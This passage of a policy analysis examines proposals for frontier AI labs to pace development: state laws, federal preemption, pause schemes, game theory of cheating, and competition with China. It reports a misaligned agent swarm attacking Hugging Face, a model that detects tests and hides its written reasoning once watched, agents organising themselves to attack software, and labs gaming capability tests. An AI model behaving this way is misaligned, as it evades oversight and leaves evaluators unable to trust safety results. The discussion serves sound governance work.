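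Alabama went further than the letter. On 24 August, Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall (2026) announced a subpoena, a formal demand for documents and answers, and accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight". He based the subpoena on section 8-19-9 of the state code, part of Alabama's law on deceptive trade practices. Every state has such laws, and they were not written with AI in mind. They can require a company to explain its conduct, and may lead to a lawsuit if it misled its customers, but they do not limit how fast it develops models.

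One of the subpoena's 16 requests is in tension with the letter Alabama had signed weeks before. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, the state asked the company to name everyone who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test. Investigators could use such a list to find out what OpenAI's managers knew and when, which was a central failure in this incident. But employees could become less willing to speak up if they learn that their names may end up in a legal file.

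On 9 September, within a week of the legislators' statement, Newsom signed two California bills on outside checks of AI systems. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a voluntary scheme under the state's Government Operations Agency for "independent verification organizations", which would assess AI systems and models. His office says the law takes effect on 1 January and sets requirements for these organisations' expertise and methods. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. Newsom called for "sustained action from every level of government" in a statement carried by MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

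The two bills address who might check a pact, which the legislators had left open. A lab that joined a pact could hire a credible verifier from a pool with publicly known standards. But the scheme in SB 813 is voluntary, and the bills do not add a yearly audit to SB 53, so California still does not require companies to let an inspector in.

### The threat of preemption

Federal law could preempt, or override, even the limited duties that the three state laws impose. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

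For more than a year, federal politicians had been trying to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a larger bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026* reports that House Republicans considered attaching a similar ban to the annual defence bill that autumn but decided against it. Wiener told The New Republic that the idea "keeps coming back".

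President Trump then turned to an executive order in December 2025. Its supporters hoped to challenge state AI laws for burdening interstate commerce or conflicting with federal policy. JD Supra explained that such an order does not itself preempt state law. A challenger must still persuade a court, or a federal agency must act under powers granted by Congress. Until then, companies must keep obeying the state laws, though the threat of a lawsuit may make a state more cautious about enforcing or extending them.

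Only Congress could settle the matter directly. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that might have done so, the Great American AI Act. It would have banned states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In return, it offered federal rules for frontier labs. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* showed that these rules closely tracked the three state laws.

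Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It included independent third-party checks, but Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* that it still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill's sponsors listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 in a summary of the laws it would displace, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill was before Congress when the sponsors of the three state laws wrote their September statement.

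Supporters of a single national rule worry about the number of states that might legislate. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer, who works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Congress that many states were about to import European-style regulation, with consequences for small businesses, economic growth and national security. The worry has some basis, since DC Journal cites a count of 210 AI-related bills in 42 states in 2025. A start-up that sells software nationwide could struggle to follow dozens of different rules, and even tracking bills that fail takes time.

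The argument is much weaker against the three frontier laws. They use the same thresholds and almost the same definitions, and a large lab could satisfy all three by reporting within 72 hours, hiring an auditor and filing a few extra forms. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many companies to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, which would turn the three laws into something like a national standard without action by Congress. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative-leaning research group, found in April that state AI law as a whole was not the "dire 'patchwork'" that the Trump administration described.

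The three laws also leave room for federal rules. California and New York may accept a federal system of incident reporting in place of their own if it is at least substantially equivalent, although New York still wants copies of the reports. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal regime in place of its whole act if that regime includes comparable audits. The sponsors thus object less to national rules than to national rules that remove state protections without matching them. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, made the same complaint about the June draft, saying in a statement quoted by ArcaMax that it would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

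In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI takes a position between the two camps. He called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. This seems the fairest assessment of the draft. A federal regulator could cover every American lab, while the RAISE Act reaches only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. If pacing is to become law, Congress is the more natural place for it, because a state that tried to slow training on its own might see the training move elsewhere. But a federal law that barred states from acting and did not address pacing itself would rule out state limits without creating federal ones.

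The White House was meanwhile preparing its own framework for overseeing the most powerful models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that industry representatives saw it at a meeting in early August but could not photograph it, and that the final version had no process for reporting incidents to the public. In early September, the signers could not count on their laws surviving or on the federal government replacing them with anything stricter. An agreement between companies had one practical advantage, because preemption would displace state laws but not a private pact.

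## What would be slowed, and until when

The legislators did not say what the pact should limit. Published designs include four main options: the computing power used in training, the use of AI in AI research, scores on capability tests, and when a lab uses or releases a model. A lab could still make some progress under a limit on any one of these.

### Four things to limit

Computing power is the easiest to count. The three state laws already use a figure of 10^26 operations, though only to decide which developers they cover. A pact could make such a figure a ceiling on any single training run, which would bind only the labs about to attempt the largest runs. A lab below the ceiling could still get more out of the same number of operations with better algorithms or data, or use more computing power outside that run. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord described a shift in computing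 power from a model's initial training to running the model, known as inference. Labs can use inference to improve a finished model's answers or as part of a more complex training programme. Both improve the model without adding to the count for the original run.

A pact could instead limit the share of a lab's chips that goes to developing stronger models. This covers more kinds of work, but the amount of computing power allowed would grow as the lab added chips. If a lab cut that work from 50% of its chips to 5% and then doubled its number of chips every year, the work would regain its original computing power in a little over three years.

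Limits on using AI in AI research are aimed at recursive self-improvement, and their effect depends heavily on how a pact defines it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, and in June 2026 the company said it had not reached that point. A ban using that definition would forbid nothing that labs were then doing. A limit on AI assistance in general would constrain them immediately. By November, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). METR's simple forecast, as reported in Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement*, is that AI will automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. If that is right, the general limit would constrain labs more over time. Labs could still advance with human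 researchers and whatever older models the pact allowed. Someone would also have to decide what counts as AI research, which is hard when the same engineers work on both products and experiments with the same tools.

A capability checkpoint takes effect when a model reaches a set test score. It binds whichever lab reaches the score first, and possibly its rivals too. A lab could avoid it by training a model to do badly on the tests, or by improving skills the tests don't cover.

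A limit based on dates is simpler. A lab could promise to wait a certain number of days between finishing a model and releasing it, and anyone can see when a model goes on sale. But the lab could still use the model in the meantime, including to build the next one. Elon Musk suggested something similar in September when he said that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. A release delay would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. A pact would have to delay internal use as well to cover such models, and outsiders cannot check that without access to the lab.

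### A pause set off by a failed test

The idea that one lab's test result should stop its rivals too goes back at least to September 2023, when Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked it out in detail. Both were at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. An open letter that year had called for a general moratorium on frontier development. Alaga and Schuett wanted labs to stop only when a test had given them a reason to. Their scheme has five steps:

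1. Labs or outside bodies test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer also stops developing similar models, restricts access to any that customers already use, and publishes no related research.
3. The other labs learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, works out why it failed and puts safeguards in place.
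5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the threshold that set off the pause.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who holds the power.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks that labs pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Labs, outside bodies or both | Nobody; public pressure and whistleblowers only | Each lab for itself |
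| Contract between labs | An outside auditor | The other labs, with contractual penalties | The labs together |
| One auditor for all labs | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | A regulator |

The legislators' MAP Framework would be jointly negotiated and open to outside checks, which would put it somewhere between the contract and the single auditor. Alaga and Schuett thought the single auditor came close to the best balance of desirability and feasibility, and wanted a legal requirement eventually. They had doubts about the contract, partly because a lab could break it and pay the penalty.

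Alaga and Schuett deliberately did not specify the score at which a model fails or what makes two models "similar". If all frontier models count as similar, one failure halts the whole industry, whereas under a narrow definition rivals carry on. The scheme has become easier to put into practice in one respect. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett knew of no evaluation for a model's ability to exploit software vulnerabilities, but by 2026 OpenAI had both such tests and a published threshold.

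Labs could also abuse the trigger. A leading lab might falsely declare a failure in order to hold back its competitors. If the labs used different auditors, a lab that had fallen behind might provoke a pause to catch up. Even an honest pause could end badly if researchers spent it improving their methods on small models, because capabilities might jump when large training runs resumed. Alaga and Schuett concluded that a pause has to slow capability research, not only product releases.

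### Fixed shares, older models and a cap on risk

In August 2026, AI Futures Project published proposals it called tentative. Most would apply all the time, not only after a failed test. The group pictured the US government enforcing them, but thought coordination between companies might be enough for some.

The simplest proposal is a temporary halt to improving frontier models, including those that labs use only internally. A government could enforce it by making labs use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training. Labs could still prepare training data for later and make existing models cheaper to run. The group meant the halt to last only until a rule that allows training was ready.

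One such rule would require a lab to use at least 70% of its computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the group would make labs publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%. A lab that hid capability work there would fund the work and then hand the findings to its competitors. But labs might keep their best methods out of experiments that rivals can read, which would make the safety research less relevant. The group would therefore start the safety share at around 5% and raise it once the arrangement worked. Labs would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Otherwise an outside firm could buy access to a lab's model, use it to produce training material and send that material back to the lab.

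As an alternative to shares, labs could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for AI research. The public would then get new models before the labs' own researchers could use them for that work. The rule would slow a lab's research very little if AI hardly speeds it up and a lot if it does, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement is near have less reason to oppose it. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project post objected that it is hard to say when training ends, and that capabilities could build up for months without real-world feedback on alignment.

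For the long run, the group prefers a cap on risk itself. Several outside assessors would estimate the chance that a lab's work leads to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and the lab would have to stay below a limit such as 1% a month. That figure comes from an illustration, which supposed that the most dangerous stretch of development would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which regulation could reduce to about 40%. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months produce a total risk of about 42%. But pacing is supposed to lengthen this stretch. If it lasted 30 months, each company's limit would have to fall to about 0.6% a month to keep the total near 40%. The group admitted that 1% is enormous compared with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per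 flight hour.

Fixed shares are hard to fake and apply to every lab equally, but most of the time they gain comes at lower capability levels, when extra time is worth least. A risk cap would slow labs when the danger is greatest and would reward them for choosing safer methods, but it depends on the assessors' judgement. Companies will try to influence that judgement, and a government could use it against a firm it dislikes.

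None of the proposals has a fixed end date, but competition with China limits how long a slowdown could last. AI Futures Project put the American lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs halted. It expected the United States to speed up again if China were about to overtake it. Pacing by American labs alone would therefore gain about a year at most.

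### Amodei's three steps

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the best-known proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), after the legislators' call, so they were not responding to it. The proposal gives only the month of publication, but WLRN dates it to 12 September, nine days after the call.

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In 2023 he had seen little point in a slowdown, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He now argued that even an extra year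 or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if labs used the time well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the uses he proposed, including more careful operations, alignment research, longer testing, and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model.

Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, outsiders with lasting, employee-like access who check whether a lab keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself only to this step. It sets no limits of its own, since the evaluators can only hold a lab to what it has promised. Limits would come in the next step, when companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on how fast "unchecked" AI progress may go. Amodei thought some of this would need government support for legal reasons. In the last step, democratic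 governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of such agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei considered a global pause unlikely and wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible in the meantime, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

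Amodei wrote that companies could pace development without halting training. They would take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he preferred regulation to a voluntary pact because it also reaches companies that refuse to cooperate. But since laws take time, he wanted companies to start setting standards together in the meantime. His proposal is close to what the legislators had asked for, but it gives more detail about outside checks and not much more about what to limit.

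One level of the global agreement would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objected that satellites can count missiles but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement, because a data centre where a model trains its successor looks the same from outside as one where it answers questions about recipes. That objection is sound for a speed limit. Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned to principles for legislation and proposed a waiting period, which can be counted in days. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help with research on future models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, as Freedom Bunker reported. An inspector inside the lab could compare the date training ended with the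 date the model was first used for that research, though the lab and the inspector would still have to agree on when training ended.

### One model past a cyber threshold

Suppose a lab finishes training a model on 1 March, and tests show that it passes OpenAI's critical threshold for cyber capability. Two rival labs are a few months behind.

If all three labs share an auditor, as Alaga and Schuett would prefer, the auditor informs them all of the failure. The lab that built the model isolates it, stops training it and keeps it off the market. The rivals stop developing similar models, even if their own have passed every test so far. Nobody resumes until the auditor agrees. The auditor would have to base that decision on whether the lab can contain the model, monitor it and control who uses it. It could hardly wait for the model to lose its hacking skill, since the lab's next model would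 probably have it too.

Under AI Futures Project's fixed shares, the test result has no automatic effect. All three labs were already limited to 5% for capability research, and they carry on as before. The lab with the new model could sell it to help fill its 70% quota for outside customers. The government might respond to the result by raising that quota, and a 100% quota would amount to a halt.

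The nine-month rule would also let the lab sell the model, but would keep it out of AI research until 1 December. The restriction would end then whether or not anyone had judged the model safe. Under a risk cap, assessors would have to make a new estimate of the lab's risk, which would probably be higher. The lab might then have to withdraw the model from internal use or monitor it more closely until the estimate fell below the limit. The rivals could continue as long as their own estimates stayed low enough.

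Amodei's September plan is the least definite about what would be slowed and until when. The embedded evaluators would check whether the lab follows its own policy for such a model, and would report any incident. The lab would have to stop only if that policy or an agreed industry standard required it, and the same would apply to its rivals. Work would continue once the evaluators were satisfied. Under the waiting period Amodei proposed in November, the model could not help build its successor before 30 April, or 30 May if the law set 90 days.

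OpenAI faced almost this situation with GPT-6 Astra, which it released after judging for itself that the safeguards were good enough. Neither the fixed shares nor the nine-month rule would have prevented that release. Both target the speed of AI research, so a pact meant to keep dangerous hacking tools from spreading would also need checkpoints. Alaga and Schuett's scheme would have taken the decision away from OpenAI, but it would also have interrupted labs that had not built such a model.

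### "Demonstrably surpassed"

Bores and colleagues' condition for ending the pact compares how fast safety and capabilities progress, so someone would have to measure both in the same unit. Capabilities have rough overall measures, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which AI Futures Project suggested using. Alignment has only partial measures, such as how often a model attacks forbidden targets in a simulation or how many violations a monitor catches. Astra, unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked no forbidden targets in OpenAI's simulation. If a capability index rose by ten points between the two models, these results still wouldn't show whether safety or capabilities had improved faster, and rescaling the index could change the apparent answer.

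The safety figures are also becoming less reliable. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning once it had learned that someone was reading it. A fall in bad behaviour could therefore mean that a model is better aligned, or only that it is better at recognising tests. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* separates progress on safety from the ability to evaluate risk. The word "demonstrably" requires both, and labs could make progress on safety while becoming less able to prove it.

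Measuring effort instead, such as the money or computing power that labs spend on safety and capabilities research, would be difficult because the two kinds of research overlap. Alaga and Schuett pointed out that training a model on human feedback makes it both safer and more capable, so the same work would count as both.

Risk is the most promising common unit for comparing safety with capabilities. More capable models tend to raise the chance of a catastrophe and better safeguards lower it, so if the estimated risk falls while capabilities grow, safety is ahead by this measure. The estimate could still be very high, so a sensible pact would also require it to stay below some limit for a while. This is close to AI Futures Project's risk cap and, like it, depends on numerical risk estimates. The group noted that METR's existing report on frontier risk contained none.

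The lack of agreed measures is therefore a serious objection to the legislators' condition. Without them, the labs could declare success whenever the pact became inconvenient, or a strict verifier could extend it indefinitely. People inside the labs have not solved the problem either. thezvi writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Boaz Barak of OpenAI has described a future in which humans keep control with the help of well-aligned AI, but that this future depends on a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know a good way to set.

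Supporters of pacing can reply that a pact does not need to compare speeds, because it can set fixed checkpoints for judging whether particular safeguards are good enough for a particular capability. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, defines pacing in this "if-then" way. Somebody first specifies which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and sets thresholds for them. If a lab crosses one, it faces incentives to move resources from that research into spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. For the critical cyber threshold, a pact could require that a model fail to break out of its test environment in a set number of attempts by outside experts. A verifier could check this without estimating how fast alignment research is going.

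Checkpoints work well for deciding when a lab may take its next step, but they cover only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. ExploitGym, for example, measured whether agents could attack software, but in July hundreds of them unexpectedly organised themselves to do it.

Someone also has to decide whether a lab has passed. OpenAI's *AI policy window*, published in September 2026, accepts that confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of progress, but OpenAI itself decided whether it was confident enough to release Astra. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a similar complaint about Amodei, whose company was by then winning the race and preparing to go public. Giving the decision to a government does not satisfy everyone either. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI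 but had not addressed how to align the officials who would control it.

A decision-maker also needs real power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a plan for compulsory testing of new models by CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre. Under that plan, CAISI could not have blocked a release, and a developer could have gone ahead if the centre missed its deadline. A checkpoint in a private pact would be just as weak if the labs gave their verifier too few staff or kept the right to go ahead without its answer.

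The legislators described a single endpoint, after which the labs could stop cooperating. With checkpoints, a lab that passed one would move on to the next, and the pact would last as long as new models brought new dangers. This suits the problem better because safeguards go out of date, but companies would have to accept limits with no set end date.

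## Why a company would join, and why it might cheat

Such limits burden a lab as soon as it accepts them, while the gain in safety depends mostly on what its competitors do. Bores and colleagues therefore asked the labs to "work together" rather than asking any one of them to hold back first. The usual worry is losing ground to less cautious rivals, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that each lab may consider itself one of the cautious ones and conclude that it should keep going. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which lab is ahead.

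In a comment that Willison (2026) republished, Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who does not favour slowing down, went further. He suggested that the lab with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and give everyone else access to it. The frontier would then, by definition, stand still, but only until another lab used that model to help build a better one. The new leader would have to accept the same rule, so Howard's proposal also needs a promise from every lab that might take the lead.

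### The temptation to race

This situation is known as a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios used in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In a prisoner's dilemma, two parties would both gain by cooperating, but each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. The table gives an example with two labs, using illustrative payoffs where higher numbers are better.

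| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A paces | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Lab A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If Lab B paces, Lab A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for Lab A in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy. Lab B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paced. Exchanging promises does not help, because a lab that has promised to pace still gains 1 by breaking its word.

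Now suppose the labs sign a pact with outside checks. Inspectors have a probability p of catching a lab that secretly races, and a lab that is caught suffers a loss L. If the other lab keeps to the pact, cheating yields 4 − pL on average and pacing yields 3, so pacing is the better choice when pL exceeds 1. The same condition holds if the other lab cheats, because cheating then yields 1 − pL and pacing yields 0. The loss therefore has to exceed 2 if the chance of detection is 50%, and 10 if the chance is 10%.

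The gain from cheating could be much larger than 1. Karpf notes that Anthropic was advertising a $30 trillion potential market. If racing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, pL would have to exceed 7 to deter a lab from cheating while its rival paced. Recursive self-improvement would increase the gain further, because a short secret lead might become permanent.

The table also describes two evenly matched labs, but a lab that is well behind has less reason to sign, since a pact might keep it in second place.

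### When only trust is missing

The problem changes if each lab fears a catastrophe enough to value racing alone at only 2, even with the commercial lead it brings. If the other lab paces, pacing now yields 3 and racing 2, so mutual pacing is each lab's first choice and neither wants to cheat. If the other lab races, pacing still yields 0 and racing 1. Each lab therefore wants to do whatever the other does, a situation game theorists call an assurance game.

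A lab does better to pace if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to pace too. If that probability is q, pacing yields 3q on average and racing yields 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1, so pacing is better once q exceeds one half. This threshold is harder to meet with more labs. Suppose a lab has five rivals, any one of which could spoil the pact by racing, and each is 90% likely to comply, independently of the others. There is then a 59% chance that all five comply. If each is only 85% likely to comply, that chance falls to 44%, and the lab does better to race.

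In the prisoner's dilemma, outside checks must lead to a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating. In the assurance game, they only have to convince each lab that the others are complying, so a pact could hold with weak penalties or none.

The labs' leaders mostly talked as if they were in an assurance game. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in late July that pacing was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. But a lab that planned to cheat would say much the same. Anthropic's June paper also described incentives that fit a prisoner's dilemma. It called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because a lab that continued while others paused could inherit the lead.

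Labs' actions are better evidence than their statements, but there are few relevant actions to judge by. OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face incident suggests that a leading lab will accept some delay without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But OpenAI had its own security failure to fix, which is a stronger reason to stop than a general worry about the next model.

### What the labs said they would do

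The clearest conditional offer came from Anthropic in June. If there were systems for verifying a slowdown, the company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This prediction does not bind the company. Anthropic added that a meaningful slowdown would need well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and that someone would have to decide what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. It promised research and meetings to help build the missing systems. Until they exist, Anthropic can keep developing at full speed without contradicting its statement.

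OpenAI was vaguer, saying in its endorsement of the employees' letter that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", as quoted by TheZvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman wanted the government to hold the tools and make the decisions, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, whereas the legislators called for a pact that the companies would negotiate themselves.

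After Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September, Altman said OpenAI would adopt them too, Outlook India reported. So both companies were willing to accept inspection first and leave the speed limits for later. That order makes sense because inspection builds the trust that an assurance game requires, and it is also easier for the companies to accept than speed limits.

Amodei's position on pausing is less clear. In November, he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though he still argued for a slower pace. Five months earlier, Anthropic had expected to pause temporarily if others did. A rival deciding how much to rely on Anthropic's offer would want to know whether it still includes a pause.

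### The six-month pause that did not happen

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a letter calling on all labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No lab paused, and the institute's *Statement* (2026) concedes that the call "was not heeded". Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, a few months after signing.

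The letter said that the pause should be verifiable and include all key actors. But it was only an appeal to the labs. Nobody was responsible for checking whether they paused, and no lab had offered to stop if the others did too.

Felstead attributes the failure to a lack of trust, since no lab could be sure the others would follow. But if most labs shared Amodei's view that the models of 2023 were too weak to learn much from, they saw little value in a joint pause, and even perfect verification would not have persuaded them. The episode is good evidence that an appeal alone achieves little, but weaker evidence that a lack of trust was the cause. The legislators of 2026 at least had an audience that saw some use in slowing down.

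### The argument about China

A pact between American labs would leave their Chinese competitors free to continue. House Speaker Mike Johnson made this his main argument against a slowdown in a CNN interview on 13 September. "We will lose the race to China," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*. Murphy's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026) quotes Johnson as predicting that China "will overlap us". Two days later, Johnson again ruled out a moratorium but said AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

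Johnson objected to government action, so in principle he did not rule out a private pact. But his reasoning leaves little room for one, because if slowing development would make the United States lose its lead, that would happen whether Congress or the companies decided to slow down.

AI Futures Project replied in August that if American labs slowed down, China would slow down too. Chinese companies would have worse American algorithms and models to steal, and less capable American models to distil from. Distillation means training another model on a model's answers to prompts.

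Johnson is right that the lead is short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two or three months.

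Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a 2.7% difference in performance between the two countries' top models, from Stanford University's AI Index. A difference in scores is a poor guide to how many months it would take to close. Estimates based on public releases may also understate the American lead, because US labs often keep their best models internal for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to account for this delay.

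There is also good evidence that Chinese labs rely on American models. Toner (2026) told the Senate in April that Anthropic had linked three Chinese firms to more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million interactions that it judged to be attempts at distillation. ChinaTalk mentions a later campaign by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that distillation also saves Chinese developers' scarce computing power, and that once one of them has distilled an American model, others can distil from its model.

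These counts measure the scale of copying but not how much it helps. ChinaTalk relies on the Institute for Progress for an estimate of the benefit. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about half, or 6.5 months. The evidence for that figure is thin, and the figure leaves out other ways of following a leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes one, in which competitors learn from a breakthrough what is possible and then put effort into reproducing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

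If Chinese labs have less to copy, even a modest slowdown on their side could double the time that a pact gains. Suppose, using invented figures, that American labs have a seven-month lead and cut their speed by half. Chinese labs would catch up after 14 months at full speed, but would need 28 months if having less to copy slowed them by a quarter.

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on AI-assisted research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back from release would probably preserve the lead, because Chinese labs would have to wait for new models to learn from. But labs can keep using unreleased models, so this limit, though the easiest to defend against Johnson's argument, does the least to address the danger that worried the legislators.

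The AI Futures Project's reply also weakens as American labs get better at preventing distillation. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though the company expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards keep working, Chinese progress will depend less on American labs, so slowing those labs will slow China less. But the American lead should also grow, which would leave more time for pacing.

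According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei accepts that the lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down. In a separate paper, Anthropic argued that stricter controls on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Such controls are hard to apply. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that Chinese firms can rent advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and that Beijing can retaliate by restricting rare earth exports.

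The controls may also make it harder to bring Chinese labs into a pact. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Some distrust already existed. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) observed that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days before its June paper. The Institute for Progress recommended using the two governments' AI dialogue to draft joint guidelines and prepare verification measures, which would at least start to address the distrust.

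Johnson's argument is strong against a long slowdown by American labs alone, but much weaker against a short one or one that ends if China comes close to catching up. The legislators set no time limit and did not mention China, so they had no answer to his argument in its stronger form.

### Open-weight models and smaller firms

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, modify and run them. No company can recall such a model once people have copied it. Axios reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached frontier-level performance in July. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026.

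This limits what a pact could do about misuse. If its members held back a model with dangerous hacking skills, an open-weight developer might publish something similar a few months later. The pact would still give defenders those months to fix vulnerable software. Open-weight developers who learn from closed models might also take longer than usual to catch up. The pact would also reduce the risk that a member loses control of its own, more capable model.

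Some likely members may not want such a pact. In July, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang argued for spreading powerful AI widely. They see concentrating it in a few hands as the greater danger.

Smaller firms are a less immediate problem, because few can afford the largest training runs. But a pact that copied the state laws' revenue threshold would miss a well-funded start-up that sells nothing. Several such start-ups are trying to build self-improving AI, according to The Logic's *Anthropic says world needs option to slow AI development*. They could start from an open-weight model and hire researchers frustrated by the limits at a larger lab. A threshold based on computing power or tested capabilities would cover more of them, if they agreed to join.

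### What a cheat could lose without a law

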